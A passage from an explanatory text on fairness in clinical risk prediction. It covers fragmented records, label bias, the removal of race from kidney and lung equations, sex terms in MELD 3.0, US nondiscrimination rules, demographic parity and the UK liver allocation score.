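A patient who uses several unconnected health systems leaves part of the record in each. If another clinic measured her blood sugar, a model at the first hospital has no result to work with. Huang and colleagues measured this problem, which they call a lack of data continuity, by comparing hospital records with insurance claims, which cover visits elsewhere too:

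$$\text{continuity} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{outpatient visits in record}}{\text{outpatient visits in claims}} + \frac{\text{hospital stays in record}}{\text{hospital stays in claims}}\right).$$

High continuity meant 20% or more, which is a low bar, but only a quarter of the diabetes patients under the first definition reached it.

Hispanic and Black patients had less fragmented records than white patients in this study. Continuity was high for 39% of Hispanic patients, 35% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. Insurance explains part of this difference, because 40% of patients on Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes, had high continuity, compared with 11% of those on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. Within Medicare the gap was much smaller, with high continuity for 13% of Hispanic patients, 16% of Black patients and 11% of white patients.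 The study left out people without insurance claims, whose records may be the most incomplete.

Huang and colleagues found that models trained on patients with high continuity fitted patients with low continuity less well. Researchers often restrict a study to patients with fairly complete records, so the model learns from people who differ from many of the patients it will score. Nobody can safely guess in advance which group the restriction will exclude.

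### Treatment that changed the outcome

Death is a more reliable label than cost or diagnosis because hospitals rarely record it incorrectly, but whether a patient dies still depends partly on treatment. Paulus and Kent describe models that estimate the risk of death in intensive care and help doctors decide whether further treatment is futile. If some hospitals treat patients less aggressively or provide worse care, more of their patients die, and the model learns to associate high risk with the kinds of people who go there.

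Suppose 40% of equally ill patients die if treatment continues and 60% die if the hospital withdraws it early. One fifth of Group A and four fifths of Group B go to hospitals that withdraw early. The death rate is then 44% in Group A and 56% in Group B, although the two groups were equally ill on arrival. A model that predicts 44% and 56% matches the recorded death rates. If doctors read the higher figure as a sign that treatment is pointless, they will withdraw it early from more patients in Group B, and the deaths that follow will seem to confirm the model's prediction.

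Good treatment can bias a model's predictions in the other direction. If a hospital gives a high-risk group prompt and effective care, few of them die, and a model that doesn't account for the treatment may classify the group as low-risk. If a hospital then cut back on their care, it would remove the reason their death rate was low.

### Too few patients, and what more data can fix

A model may also perform badly for a group because its training data included few members of that group. Pierson and colleagues tested this with their knee X-rays by retraining the network without any Black patients. The retrained network's predictions accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did. Predictions from networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average.

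More data does not always help, however. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show how to divide a gap in error rates into parts with different remedies. Let $\bar\gamma_a$ be a model's error rate in group $a$, averaged over many possible training sets of the same size. Then

$$\bar\gamma_a = N_a + B_a + V_a,$$

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\bar\Gamma = \left|(N_0-N_1) + (B_0-B_1) + (V_0-V_1)\right|.$$

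$N$ is noise, the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, because patients who look identical in the data have different outcomes. $B$ is bias in the statistical sense, which has nothing to do with prejudice or with label bias. It is the error that arises when a type of model cannot fit the true pattern, as when a straight line has to represent a curve. $V$ is variance, the error that comes from the accident of which patients were in the training data. (For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms include weights. Variance even reduces the error where the model's usual prediction is the wrong one.)

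| Part of the gap | Typical cause | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features reveal less about one group's outcomes | Better or additional variables |
| Bias | The model is too simple for one group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The training data include few patients from one group | More patients from that group |

Chen and colleagues estimate how much more data would help by training a model on larger and larger samples and fitting the curve $\bar\gamma_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$ to the error for each group $a$, where $n_a$ is the number of training examples from that group. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second, $\delta_a$, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. In a test on predicting income, the gap in missed cases between men and women fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000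 to 10,000 people.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients in an earlier version of the Boston database. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate. The error rate for Black patients was much higher than for Hispanic patients, although similar shares of the two groups died (10.3% and 10.9%). Group size therefore cannot fully explain the differences, which is consistent with the later audit by Meng and colleagues. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A gap that large is a reason to look for missing information, perhaps cancer stage, as well as more patients.

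If the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error rates unless it gets new information or performs worse than it could for at least one group. Some methods equalize error rates by randomly changing predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes noise as irreducible, which is true for a fixed set of features, but a hospital can often reduce it by ordering another test.

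### A model that passes every test

Chen and colleagues exclude label bias from their analysis and treat the recorded outcome as the true one. The invented example from the start can show what happens when the record is wrong. Group A again has 200 ill patients among 1,000, and Group B has 300. Doctors have diagnosed every ill patient in Group A but only two-thirds of those in Group B, so the record shows 200 cases in each group.

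In each group, a new model trained on this record gives 200 patients a score of 60% and flags them, and gives the other 800 a score of 10%. The record lists 120 of the flagged patients and 80 of the others as ill. Suppose the 100 undiagnosed patients in Group B look like the healthy patients in their group, so the model flags 10 of them.

| | Group A | Group B, according to the record | Group B, in reality |
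|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Flagging rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Outcome rate at a score of 10% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

When judged against the records, the model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups. But it misses 170 of the 300 patients who are actually ill in Group B, compared with 80 of 200 in Group A, and a low score understates the risk of illness for Group B.

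The model's sensitivity in this group depends on how many of the 100 undiagnosed patients it flags. It would have to flag 60 to match its sensitivity in Group A. That is possible if they have obvious symptoms, but people who rarely see a doctor have few symptoms or test results on record, so the true number seems closer to 10 than to 60. Researchers cannot determine the number from the record alone, because it lists all 100 as healthy.

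Real audits have the same problem. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The models missed a larger share of white patients' readmissions and raised more false alarms for Black patients. A flagged patient who needed to return to hospital but could not get there counts as a false alarm, and Wang and colleagues warn that error rates may reflect such gaps in care. A hospital that acted on the false alarms for Black patients would therefore not necessarily be wasting follow-up care on people who did not need it.

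To find out, researchers have to measure the outcome in people whom ordinary care would not have tested. In the example, doctors could test 400 patients from each group, chosen at random from those with a score of 10%. They would find about 40 cases in Group A and 85 in Group B.

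## Leaving race, sex or age out of the model

The score that ranked patients by expected cost never received anyone's race, so it met one of the simplest definitions of fairness. Fairness through unawareness requires a model to make its predictions without the protected attribute. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, write the condition as

$$\hat Y = f(X, A) = f(X),$$

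where $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $A$ is the protected attribute and $X$ is everything else the model knows about the patient.

Anyone with a list of a model's inputs can check whether it meets this definition, without waiting for outcomes or knowing each patient's group. But the definition sets no condition on the model's results, so the cost score could meet it and still leave out sicker Black patients.

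In American medicine the debate has mostly been about removing race, and hardly anyone has proposed removing sex or age. Calculators for kidney function, lung function, heart disease and childbirth used to include the patient's race, a practice known as race correction, but in recent years medical societies have removed it from many of them.

### Why medical societies took race out

One argument for removal is that two patients with the same test results should get the same care, whatever group they belong to. Applied to every kind of group, this would rule out all risk scores, because they all estimate a patient's risk from the outcomes of similar patients. The argument therefore has to be about race in particular, which patients cannot change and which hospitals have long used to justify worse care. The argument is also stronger when a race term reduces a patient's care than when it adds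 a screening test.

Another argument for leaving race out is that it is a poor stand-in for biology. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, point out that genetic differences within a racial group may be larger than those between groups. That is a good reason not to interpret a model's race term as a physiological effect. Race may still help predict the outcome, though, because a variable can predict an outcome without causing it, as a postcode often does.

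A stronger reason to leave race out is that, even when it predicts an outcome, it may be standing in for a better variable. Doctors use a calculator to advise women who have had a caesarean on whether to attempt a vaginal birth next time. The original version halved the estimated odds of success for Black and Hispanic women. According to Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, later evidence traced the difference to chronic high blood pressure, and the 2021 version uses that condition instead of race. A Black woman with normal blood pressure therefore no longer gets a worse estimate because of other women's high blood pressure.

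The third argument is that a race term entrenches error. Paediatric guidelines used to treat Black race as protective against urinary tract infection, despite much contrary evidence, and Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that Black children got delayed or inadequate treatment as a result. A doctor who tests fewer Black children will also find fewer infections in them, which can make the error look correct. This supports removing terms that are wrong, but whether a term is wrong is an empirical question, and the answer differs between calculators.

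### What a model does without the attribute

Suppose a model fits its data well but does not receive the group. For a patient with features $x$, it gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid X=x)\, P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a).$$

If a model leaves out race, sex or age, its score for people with the same remaining features is the average of the groups' risks, weighted by how many of those people belong to each group. Leaving out the attribute doesn't change the score if the groups have the same risk once those features are known. Otherwise, the score is too low for the higher-risk group and too high for the lower-risk group.

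The weights matter because other variables can reveal the attribute. Xu and colleagues consider unawareness ineffective because race may be related to a patient's zip code, socioeconomic status and predisposition to disease. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks that identified patients' recorded race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99.

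If the features identified the group perfectly, one weight would be 1 and the others 0, and the score would be the same as if the model had received race directly. The usual complaint that unawareness has little effect therefore applies best to models with many inputs, such as a neural network that uses the whole record, where removing race may change very little. The other usual complaint, that unawareness makes scores less accurate, applies best to short formulas, which include nearly all the disputed medical calculators. Removing race from a formula with three or four inputs does change the scores, and can make them wrong for the people the removal was meant to protect.

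### Kidney function

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. This estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. An eGFR below 60 for three months usually means chronic kidney disease, and an American patient with an eGFR of 20 or below can start to build up waiting time for a transplant.

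The standard equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, on the assumption that they have more creatinine in their blood than white patients with the same kidney function. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues note that the studies behind this assumption did not account for other factors, such as diet.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, fitted a replacement. With creatinine $c$ in milligrams per decilitre, it is

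$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times (1.012 \text{ if female}),$$

where $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

The first two columns of figures show the eGFR that three equations give for a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5. The last two show the median error that Inker and colleagues found when they compared estimates with directly measured kidney function.

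| Equation | If his record says Black | If it does not | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.5 | 18.5 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 18.5 | 18.5 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 19.8 | 19.8 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Under the old equation, this man could start his wait for a kidney only if his record did not say he was Black. Simply deleting the race term would have fixed that but produced the largest error in the table. The 2021 equation spreads the error over both groups. It is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, in the opposite direction, and less accurate for everyone else. (With all three equations, at least 85% of estimates came within 30% of the measured value.)

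The change is hard to defend on accuracy alone, so the case for it depends on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist and a place on the transplant list, and Black patients already tend to be diagnosed late. An estimate that is too low brings these forward, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug or withhold it. For a patient close to needing a transplant, an estimate that is too high is probably worse.

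Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, avoids much of this choice. The kidneys clear cystatin C as they do creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that an equation with both markers and no race term was more accurate than one with either marker alone, and had smaller differences between Black and other participants.

Changing the equation did not restore the years of waiting time that people had already lost. From January 2023, the American transplant network therefore required every kidney programme to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race term and to backdate their wait. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years, and that more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Only candidates registered as Black could benefit, so the remedy also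 depended on race, and a hospital that had stopped recording race could not have carried it out.

An earlier reform to kidney transplant allocation did not use race. Since 2014, a patient's waiting time has counted from the start of regular dialysis or the date of listing, whichever came first. Minority patients had often spent longer on dialysis before being listed. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that the gap in listing rates between Black and white patients then narrowed, although the rates fell in every group. Backdating may have made it less urgent to join the list early, so the lower rates do not necessarily mean that patients were worse off.

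### Lung function and heart risk

A lung-function test compares the air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. American machines traditionally lowered the expected amount by 10% to 15% for Black patients. If a Black man breathes out 3.0 litres and the uncorrected expected amount is 4.0, his result is 75% of expected. A 12% correction lowers the expected amount to 3.5 litres and raises his result to 85%, which many doctors would call healthy.

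Black Americans have smaller measured lung volumes on average. Body proportions may explain part of the difference, and polluted air, poverty and childhood illness may explain some of the rest. A separate standard for Black patients treats any lung damage from those last three causes as normal. In 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided that race should not be used to interpret lung function tests. The race-neutral equations use a single standard, a weighted average across populations.

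Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* that removing race from the equations would change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment in which the lungs hold too little air but the airways are not blocked would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $500 million for white veterans.

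The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, later disease and death almost equally well, with AUROC-type measures differing by about 0.01 at most. So accuracy in ranking patients gives no clear reason to choose one set over the other, although switching between them would put millions of people in a different category.

Not everyone who is reclassified benefits. A Black patient who now counts as impaired may get treatment or compensation, but the same result could disqualify him from working as a firefighter or lead a surgeon to conclude that he could not tolerate the removal of part of a lung. Bonner, Lagisetty and colleagues (2023) found that surgeons were less willing to offer a Black patient with lung cancer the more extensive operation when they saw results without the race correction. Testing directly what the patient can do, for example with an exercise test before surgery, would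 be better than relying on either equation.

The PREVENT equations, which the 2026 cholesterol guideline uses, drop race but keep age and sex. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) developed them on about 3.3 million adults and tested them on another 3.3 million. In the test data, the median AUROC-type measure was 0.79 for women and 0.76 for men. An optional version adds an index of neighbourhood deprivation. The index is related to race, so it may bring back some racial information, but it also describes conditions that could plausibly harm the heart.

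Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated that PREVENT, with the treatment thresholds then in use, would reduce the number of Americans taking or eligible for statins by 14.3 million. A larger proportion of Black than white adults would lose eligibility. Leaving out race does not explain all of these changes, because the older pooled cohort equations also overestimated risk in general. The guideline has since lowered the thresholds, which has probably affected who gets a statin more than leaving out race has.

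### A cancer model with and without race

The kidney and lung equations estimate a patient's current organ function. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict a future event, the return of colorectal cancer after surgery, in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors*. They used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. One approach left out race and ethnicity, another added them as a predictor, a third let the effects of the other predictors vary by race and ethnicity, and a fourth used a separate model for each group.

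| Share of recurrences missed | Hispanic patients | Non-Hispanic white patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without race and ethnicity | 12.0% | 3.1% | 8.9 points |
| Model with race and ethnicity | 9.2% | 7.9% | 1.3 points |

The model without race was also less well calibrated for minority patients, so the study is good evidence that omitting race can hurt the groups it was meant to help.

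It is weaker evidence that adding race helps them much. Nearly two thirds of the narrowing came from the model missing more recurrences among white patients, and the improvement for Hispanic patients was less than three percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two Hispanic figures, 6.0% to 18.6% and 3.9% to 14.9%, mostly overlap. The two more elaborate models did no better, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

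### The defence of race as an input

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions*, argue from the position of a doctor who wants the best result for each patient. If $U(d)$ is the patient's welfare under decision $d$, then

$$\max_d E[U(d) \mid x] \;\le\; E_A\!\left[\max_d E[U(d) \mid x, A]\right].$$

The left side is the best average result the doctor can achieve knowing only $x$, and the right side is the best average result knowing both $x$ and the group. The doctor can always ignore the group, so knowing it cannot make the best average result worse.

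Leaving out group membership can deprive patients of worthwhile treatment. The two invented groups from earlier have 1,000 patients each and base rates of 20% and 30%. Suppose the doctor knows nothing else about the patients. Treating an ill patient does 5 units of good and treating a healthy one does 2 units of harm, so treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 2/7, or about 29%. A model that leaves out group membership estimates everyone's risk at 25%, so the doctor treats nobody. If the model includes it, the doctor treats Group B, for a net gain of 300 × 5 − 700 × 2 = 100 units. Group A is no worse off, because it goes untreated either way.

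If treatment does 7 units of good instead, the threshold falls to 22% and the group-blind doctor treats everyone. Group B gains 700 units, but Group A loses 200 because the treatment does its members more harm than good on average. Leaving group membership out of the model can therefore hurt either group, depending on the treatment.

The inequality is a theorem, so critics have to question whether its assumptions hold in a clinic or whether the gain is worth having. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*. In their analysis of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, predictions without race were substantially miscalibrated for some groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same decision with or without race in the model. The others had risks close to the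 threshold, where treating and not treating are almost equally good.

This reply shows that a large calibration error can do little harm. If including race in the model gains so little, a hospital could reasonably leave it out to avoid encouraging doctors to see race as biology. Coots and colleagues add that the gain may be larger when a score is used to ration a scarce resource, since moving a few places up or down the ranking can then decide whether a patient gets any of it.

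Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give a different reason for including race in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. Models of colorectal cancer risk rely on family history, which is recorded less reliably for Black patients. A Black patient with no recorded family history may have a parent whose cancer nobody diagnosed or wrote down. Among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race made the model more accurate for them and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

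Here the race term corrects for a fault in the records, without assuming any biological difference between races. The correction is crude because a Black patient whose relatives were all healthy gets the same adjustment as one whose father's cancer went unrecorded. Collecting better family histories would be preferable, but it could take years, and patients need screening in the meantime.

The same reasoning can fail if the label is faulty, because adding race brings predictions closer to the recorded outcome, whether or not the record is right. If doctors underdiagnose sleep apnoea in Black patients, for example, including race can lower those patients' predicted risk because fewer of them have a recorded diagnosis. Manski and colleagues' result does not protect against this, because it assumes that the doctor knows the true risks. Developers should therefore check whether the features or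 the outcome are recorded less accurately for the group. A race term may be useful when the features are poor and the outcome is reliable, as in Zink and colleagues' study, but it is dangerous when the outcome itself is in doubt.

Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues criticize race-based medicine and object to using race as a proxy for biology, but they support including race in models to account for barriers to care.

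### Why few people object to sex and age

Sex changes the kidney estimate more than race did in earlier equations. For a 55-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2, the 2021 equation gives 71 for a man and 53 for a woman, so only the woman falls below the usual limit for kidney disease. Women have less muscle on average and produce less creatinine, so the same reading indicates worse kidney function in a woman. An equation that ignored sex would miss kidney disease in many women.

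The MELD score ranks patients for a liver transplant by their risk of dying within three months, using creatinine as one of its inputs. For two decades it left out sex, so women with failing kidneys received too few points. To correct this, Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) proposed *MELD 3.0*, which gives every woman an extra 1.33 points. For a patient with normal albumin, a blood protein, that raises the score as much as a 13% rise in creatinine.

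The new score also changed other terms. It moved a net 8.8% of the patients who died on the waiting list into a higher priority tier, and women benefited most. In a simulation of the national list, deaths fell from 7,850 to 7,788, a decrease of less than 1%. But changing the score costs nothing, and the American transplant network adopted the new version in July 2023.

Within about two years, American medicine removed race from the kidney equation and added sex to another score, both in the name of fairness and because of how creatinine behaves. The usual explanation, that sex is biological and race is not, is true but incomplete. The difference in creatinine between women and men has a well-understood cause in muscle mass, recorded sex is accurate for most patients, and the new term helps a group that the old score had disadvantaged. The race term had a doubtful explanation, relied on an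 unreliable label, and kept people off the transplant list.

But these are differences of degree, and a race term could do better on some of them. Zink and colleagues' adjustment, for example, has a plausible explanation and benefits the disadvantaged group. Someone who accepts the 1.33 points for women but rejects every possible race term therefore needs another reason, such as the risk that doctors will mistake the term for a biological fact.

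Leaving age out would usually reduce a model's accuracy too much. APACHE II, a long-used score for the risk of death in intensive care, gives up to 6 of its 71 points for age. Age is also easier to accept as a predictor of death than race or sex, because most people pass through the same stages of life, and a person disadvantaged by a rule that favours the young can have benefited from it earlier.

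Marital status has fewer of these advantages and no direct physiological effect. It probably stands in for age, which the model can use directly, and for support at home, much as race stood in for high blood pressure in the childbirth calculator. Its history in medicine is less ugly than that of race, which may be why nobody has campaigned to remove it, but the case for replacing it with a better variable is just as strong.

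### Separate models for women and men

A developer can go further than adding sex as an input and fit separate models for women and men, as in the PREVENT equations. Every risk factor can then have a different weight for each sex, but each model is fitted to data from about half of the patients.

Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, tested this on Dutch primary-care records. The two tasks were to predict dementia within five years among 30,985 people aged 55 to 84 and a return to hospital within 30 days among 44,938 patients. Both outcomes were more common in men.

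Separate models for women and men were no more accurate overall. For dementia, the AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.833 with logistic regression and from 0.833 to 0.808 with a more flexible method. The gaps between women and men in sensitivity and false positive rate also grew, especially for dementia. A likely reason for the poor results is that only about 700 people in the dementia sample developed it, which left a few hundred cases for each sex-specific model. PREVENT had millions of patients, so each of its models had enough data even after they were divided by sex.

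Markus also found that the single models had similar AUROCs for women and men but made different kinds of errors. For readmission, they missed a larger share of women than men among patients who returned, and wrongly flagged a smaller share of women than men among those who did not. Including sex in a model, or splitting the model by sex, does not by itself equalize errors.

### The American rule on decision tools

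American law does not require clinical models to leave out race, sex or age. The relevant regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to "patient care decision support tools". It is part of the 2024 rule that implements Section 1557, the ban on discrimination in federally funded health care. The definition in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) covers automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, so it includes paper flowcharts as well as neural networks.

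The regulation has three parts:

- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

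The prohibition took effect on 5 July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025. The list does not include marital status, but a neighbouring section, 92.208, forbids taking a patient's sex into account when using a marital status rule to decide access to care. For example, a programme could offer extra visits to widowed patients, but it could not exclude widowers.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. A 2025 letter from its Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, uses the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital that keeps the equation must make reasonable efforts to ensure that choosing "Black" on the form does not keep a patient from getting a referral or a place on a transplant list. Alternatively, the hospital could switch to the equation without race. The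 letter calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need little mitigation.

The letter suggests, among other things, testing whether a tool's output changes with the patient's race, sex or age. That test would flag Zink and colleagues' cancer model, which may help Black patients, but not the cost score, which harmed them. The duty to identify tools has the same weakness because it also concerns inputs, so a tool like the cost score falls only under the general prohibition. However, the letter mentions pulse oximeters, which have no race input, so the office seems to have read the duty more broadly than it is worded.

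The regulation was in force and unchanged on 16 July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's unofficial but continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. It does not appear to have been amended since. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

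Enforcement has become less certain. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact (unequal effects without intent) under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so officials may now be less willing to use 92.210 against a tool that produces unequal results without using race as an input.

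The July rule also deleted a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. A race term that raises Black patients' scores so that more of them get screening may therefore carry more legal risk than it did in 2024. Further changes may follow. *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (Center for Reproductive Rights, 2026) reports that HHS plans to propose a new rule on Section 1557. The group expects the rule to address sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the text when the agenda came out in July.

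## Equal selection rates and the rationing of scarce treatment

Demographic parity is a condition on a model's results, whatever its inputs. It requires the model to flag the same share of every group. With $\hat Y = 1$ for a flagged patient and $A$ for the protected attribute, the condition is

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)$$

for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$. Whether the flagged patients are ill does not enter into it.

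For risk scores, the equal selection rates criterion has two versions. The weaker one, which Paulus and Kent list, requires the same average score in each group. The stronger one requires the same distribution of scores, so that any threshold flags the same share of each group. In the two-group example, the average score is 20% in Group A and 30% in Group B, so the model fails both. Any calibrated model would fail here, because its average score in each group equals that group's base rate, and the base rates differ.

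A third version, conditional demographic parity, compares only patients who are alike in some permitted respects $L$, such as how urgent their illness is:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid L = l, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid L = l, A = b) \quad \text{for every } l.$$

Whether a model meets the condition then depends on what $L$ includes. If $L$ is the risk score itself, every model with a single threshold passes, including the one in the example. If $L$ is empty, the condition is ordinary demographic parity. Paulus and Kent note that choosing the permitted factors is a difficult question of fairness, so the conditional version shifts the dispute to that choice without resolving it.

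### What equal rates cost in the example

The model in the example flags 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B. A hospital could equalize these rates by flagging more of Group A, fewer of Group B, or both. The model gives no basis for choosing among patients with the same score, so the hospital would have to choose among them at random.

| | Original model | A raised to 40% | B cut to 20% | Both at 30% |
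|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 600 | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| Ill patients found in A (of 200) | 120 | 140 | 120 | 130 |
| Ill patients found in B (of 300) | 240 | 240 | 120 | 180 |
| Ill patients missed | 140 | 120 | 260 | 190 |
| False alarms | 240 | 420 | 160 | 290 |

Raising A's rate adds 200 patients with a 10% risk, of whom 20 are ill and 180 are not. Cutting B's rate leaves out 120 ill patients who were selected before, and nobody in A benefits. The last column matters most for rationing because it keeps the hospital's 600 places fixed. Equalizing the rates then means finding 50 fewer ill people.

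To do any of this, the hospital needs to know each patient's group and apply a different rule to each group. Demographic parity therefore often conflicts with leaving group membership out of the decision.

### When equal rates make sense

The best argument for demographic parity is that it needs no outcome data. Even if doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, anyone can count who got the service. Flagging rates are therefore useful for spotting possible problems, but that doesn't make equal rates the right target. In the earlier example of undiagnosed illness, the model flagged exactly 20% of each group and still missed 170 of the 300 ill patients in Group B. In the extra-care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, equal rates would have made matters worse. Black patients were about 12% of all patients but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so parity would have meant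 selecting fewer of them, although they were sicker than white patients with the same scores. Equal rates are a reasonable target only if there is an independent reason to think the groups need the service equally.

Equal selection rates also make sense for a service that helps everyone about equally, such as a reminder to get a vaccine. A risk score then gives little reason to prefer one patient to another, so a lottery would be fair, and it would select patients from each group at roughly equal rates.

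When a condition is more common in one group than another, demographic parity gives absurd results. Men have only about 1% of breast cancers, so a programme that sent equal shares of men and women for mammograms would either scan huge numbers of men to find very few cancers or leave most women unscreened. A dementia model that flagged equal shares of people aged 50 and 85 would have the same problem. Parity also doesn't measure how well the model selects patients within a group, so a clinic could satisfy it while selecting carefully in one group and at random in the other. Paulus and Kent call a violation of parity "probably the most common (and least rigorous) notion of unfairness".

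### Decisions in which every patient wants the same result

Breast screening and vaccine reminders differ in what a flag means for the patient, and Paulus and Kent base their account of fairness on a similar distinction. They call a decision polar if one end of the score is always better from the patient's point of view. Patients on a transplant list want to rank high, while parents screened for child abuse and patients considered for involuntary commitment want low scores. A decision is non-polar if patient and doctor both just want an accurate estimate of risk. Someone deciding whether to take a statin, for example, gains nothing from a score that is too high or too low.

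They argue that fairness is a concern only in polar decisions, because questions of justice arise when people have competing claims, and in non-polar decisions they don't. For non-polar decisions, an unbiased model is enough, and it should use race if that improves its predictions. In polar decisions, they say, even an accurate model can be unfair, and using race to move somebody up or down a list is wrong for the same reason as in lending.

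The invented example partly supports this. If a flag leads to major surgery, equalizing selection rates harms the 180 additional healthy people flagged in Group A. If it leads to nurse visits, those people lose nothing, though other patients may have wanted the visits.

But the claim is too narrow to be a general account of fairness. A model for statin decisions might be much less accurate for women because its developers spent their budget on recruiting men. Patients don't compete with each other in the clinic, yet the women had a claim on that budget. People can compete for scarce resources years before the decision, when somebody chooses whose data to collect and which test to develop. Paulus and Kent would call the result bias and want it corrected, while most people would also call it unfair, so the disagreement is partly about words.

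The distinction applies to decisions rather than models. Paulus and Kent acknowledge that doctors use the same kidney estimate to ration transplants and to set drug doses, and that the polarity of a prediction isn't always obvious. A hospital therefore cannot classify a model once for all its uses. As a rule, demographic parity is worth considering when all patients want to be flagged, but rarely in other cases.

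### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Few medical decisions are as polar as a liver transplant. Donated livers in Britain used to go to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, replaced this with a national list for most livers from brain-dead donors. Centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

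Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe how the new list works. When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and the patients to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient. One statistical model predicts survival with this liver and another predicts survival without a transplant. The score is the difference, counted over five years:

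$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{5} S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt - \int_0^{5} S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt,$$

where $S(t)$ is the predicted chance of being alive after $t$ years. Each integral is the expected time alive within those five years, usually given in days. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The patient's surgeons may decline it, and then it goes to the next.

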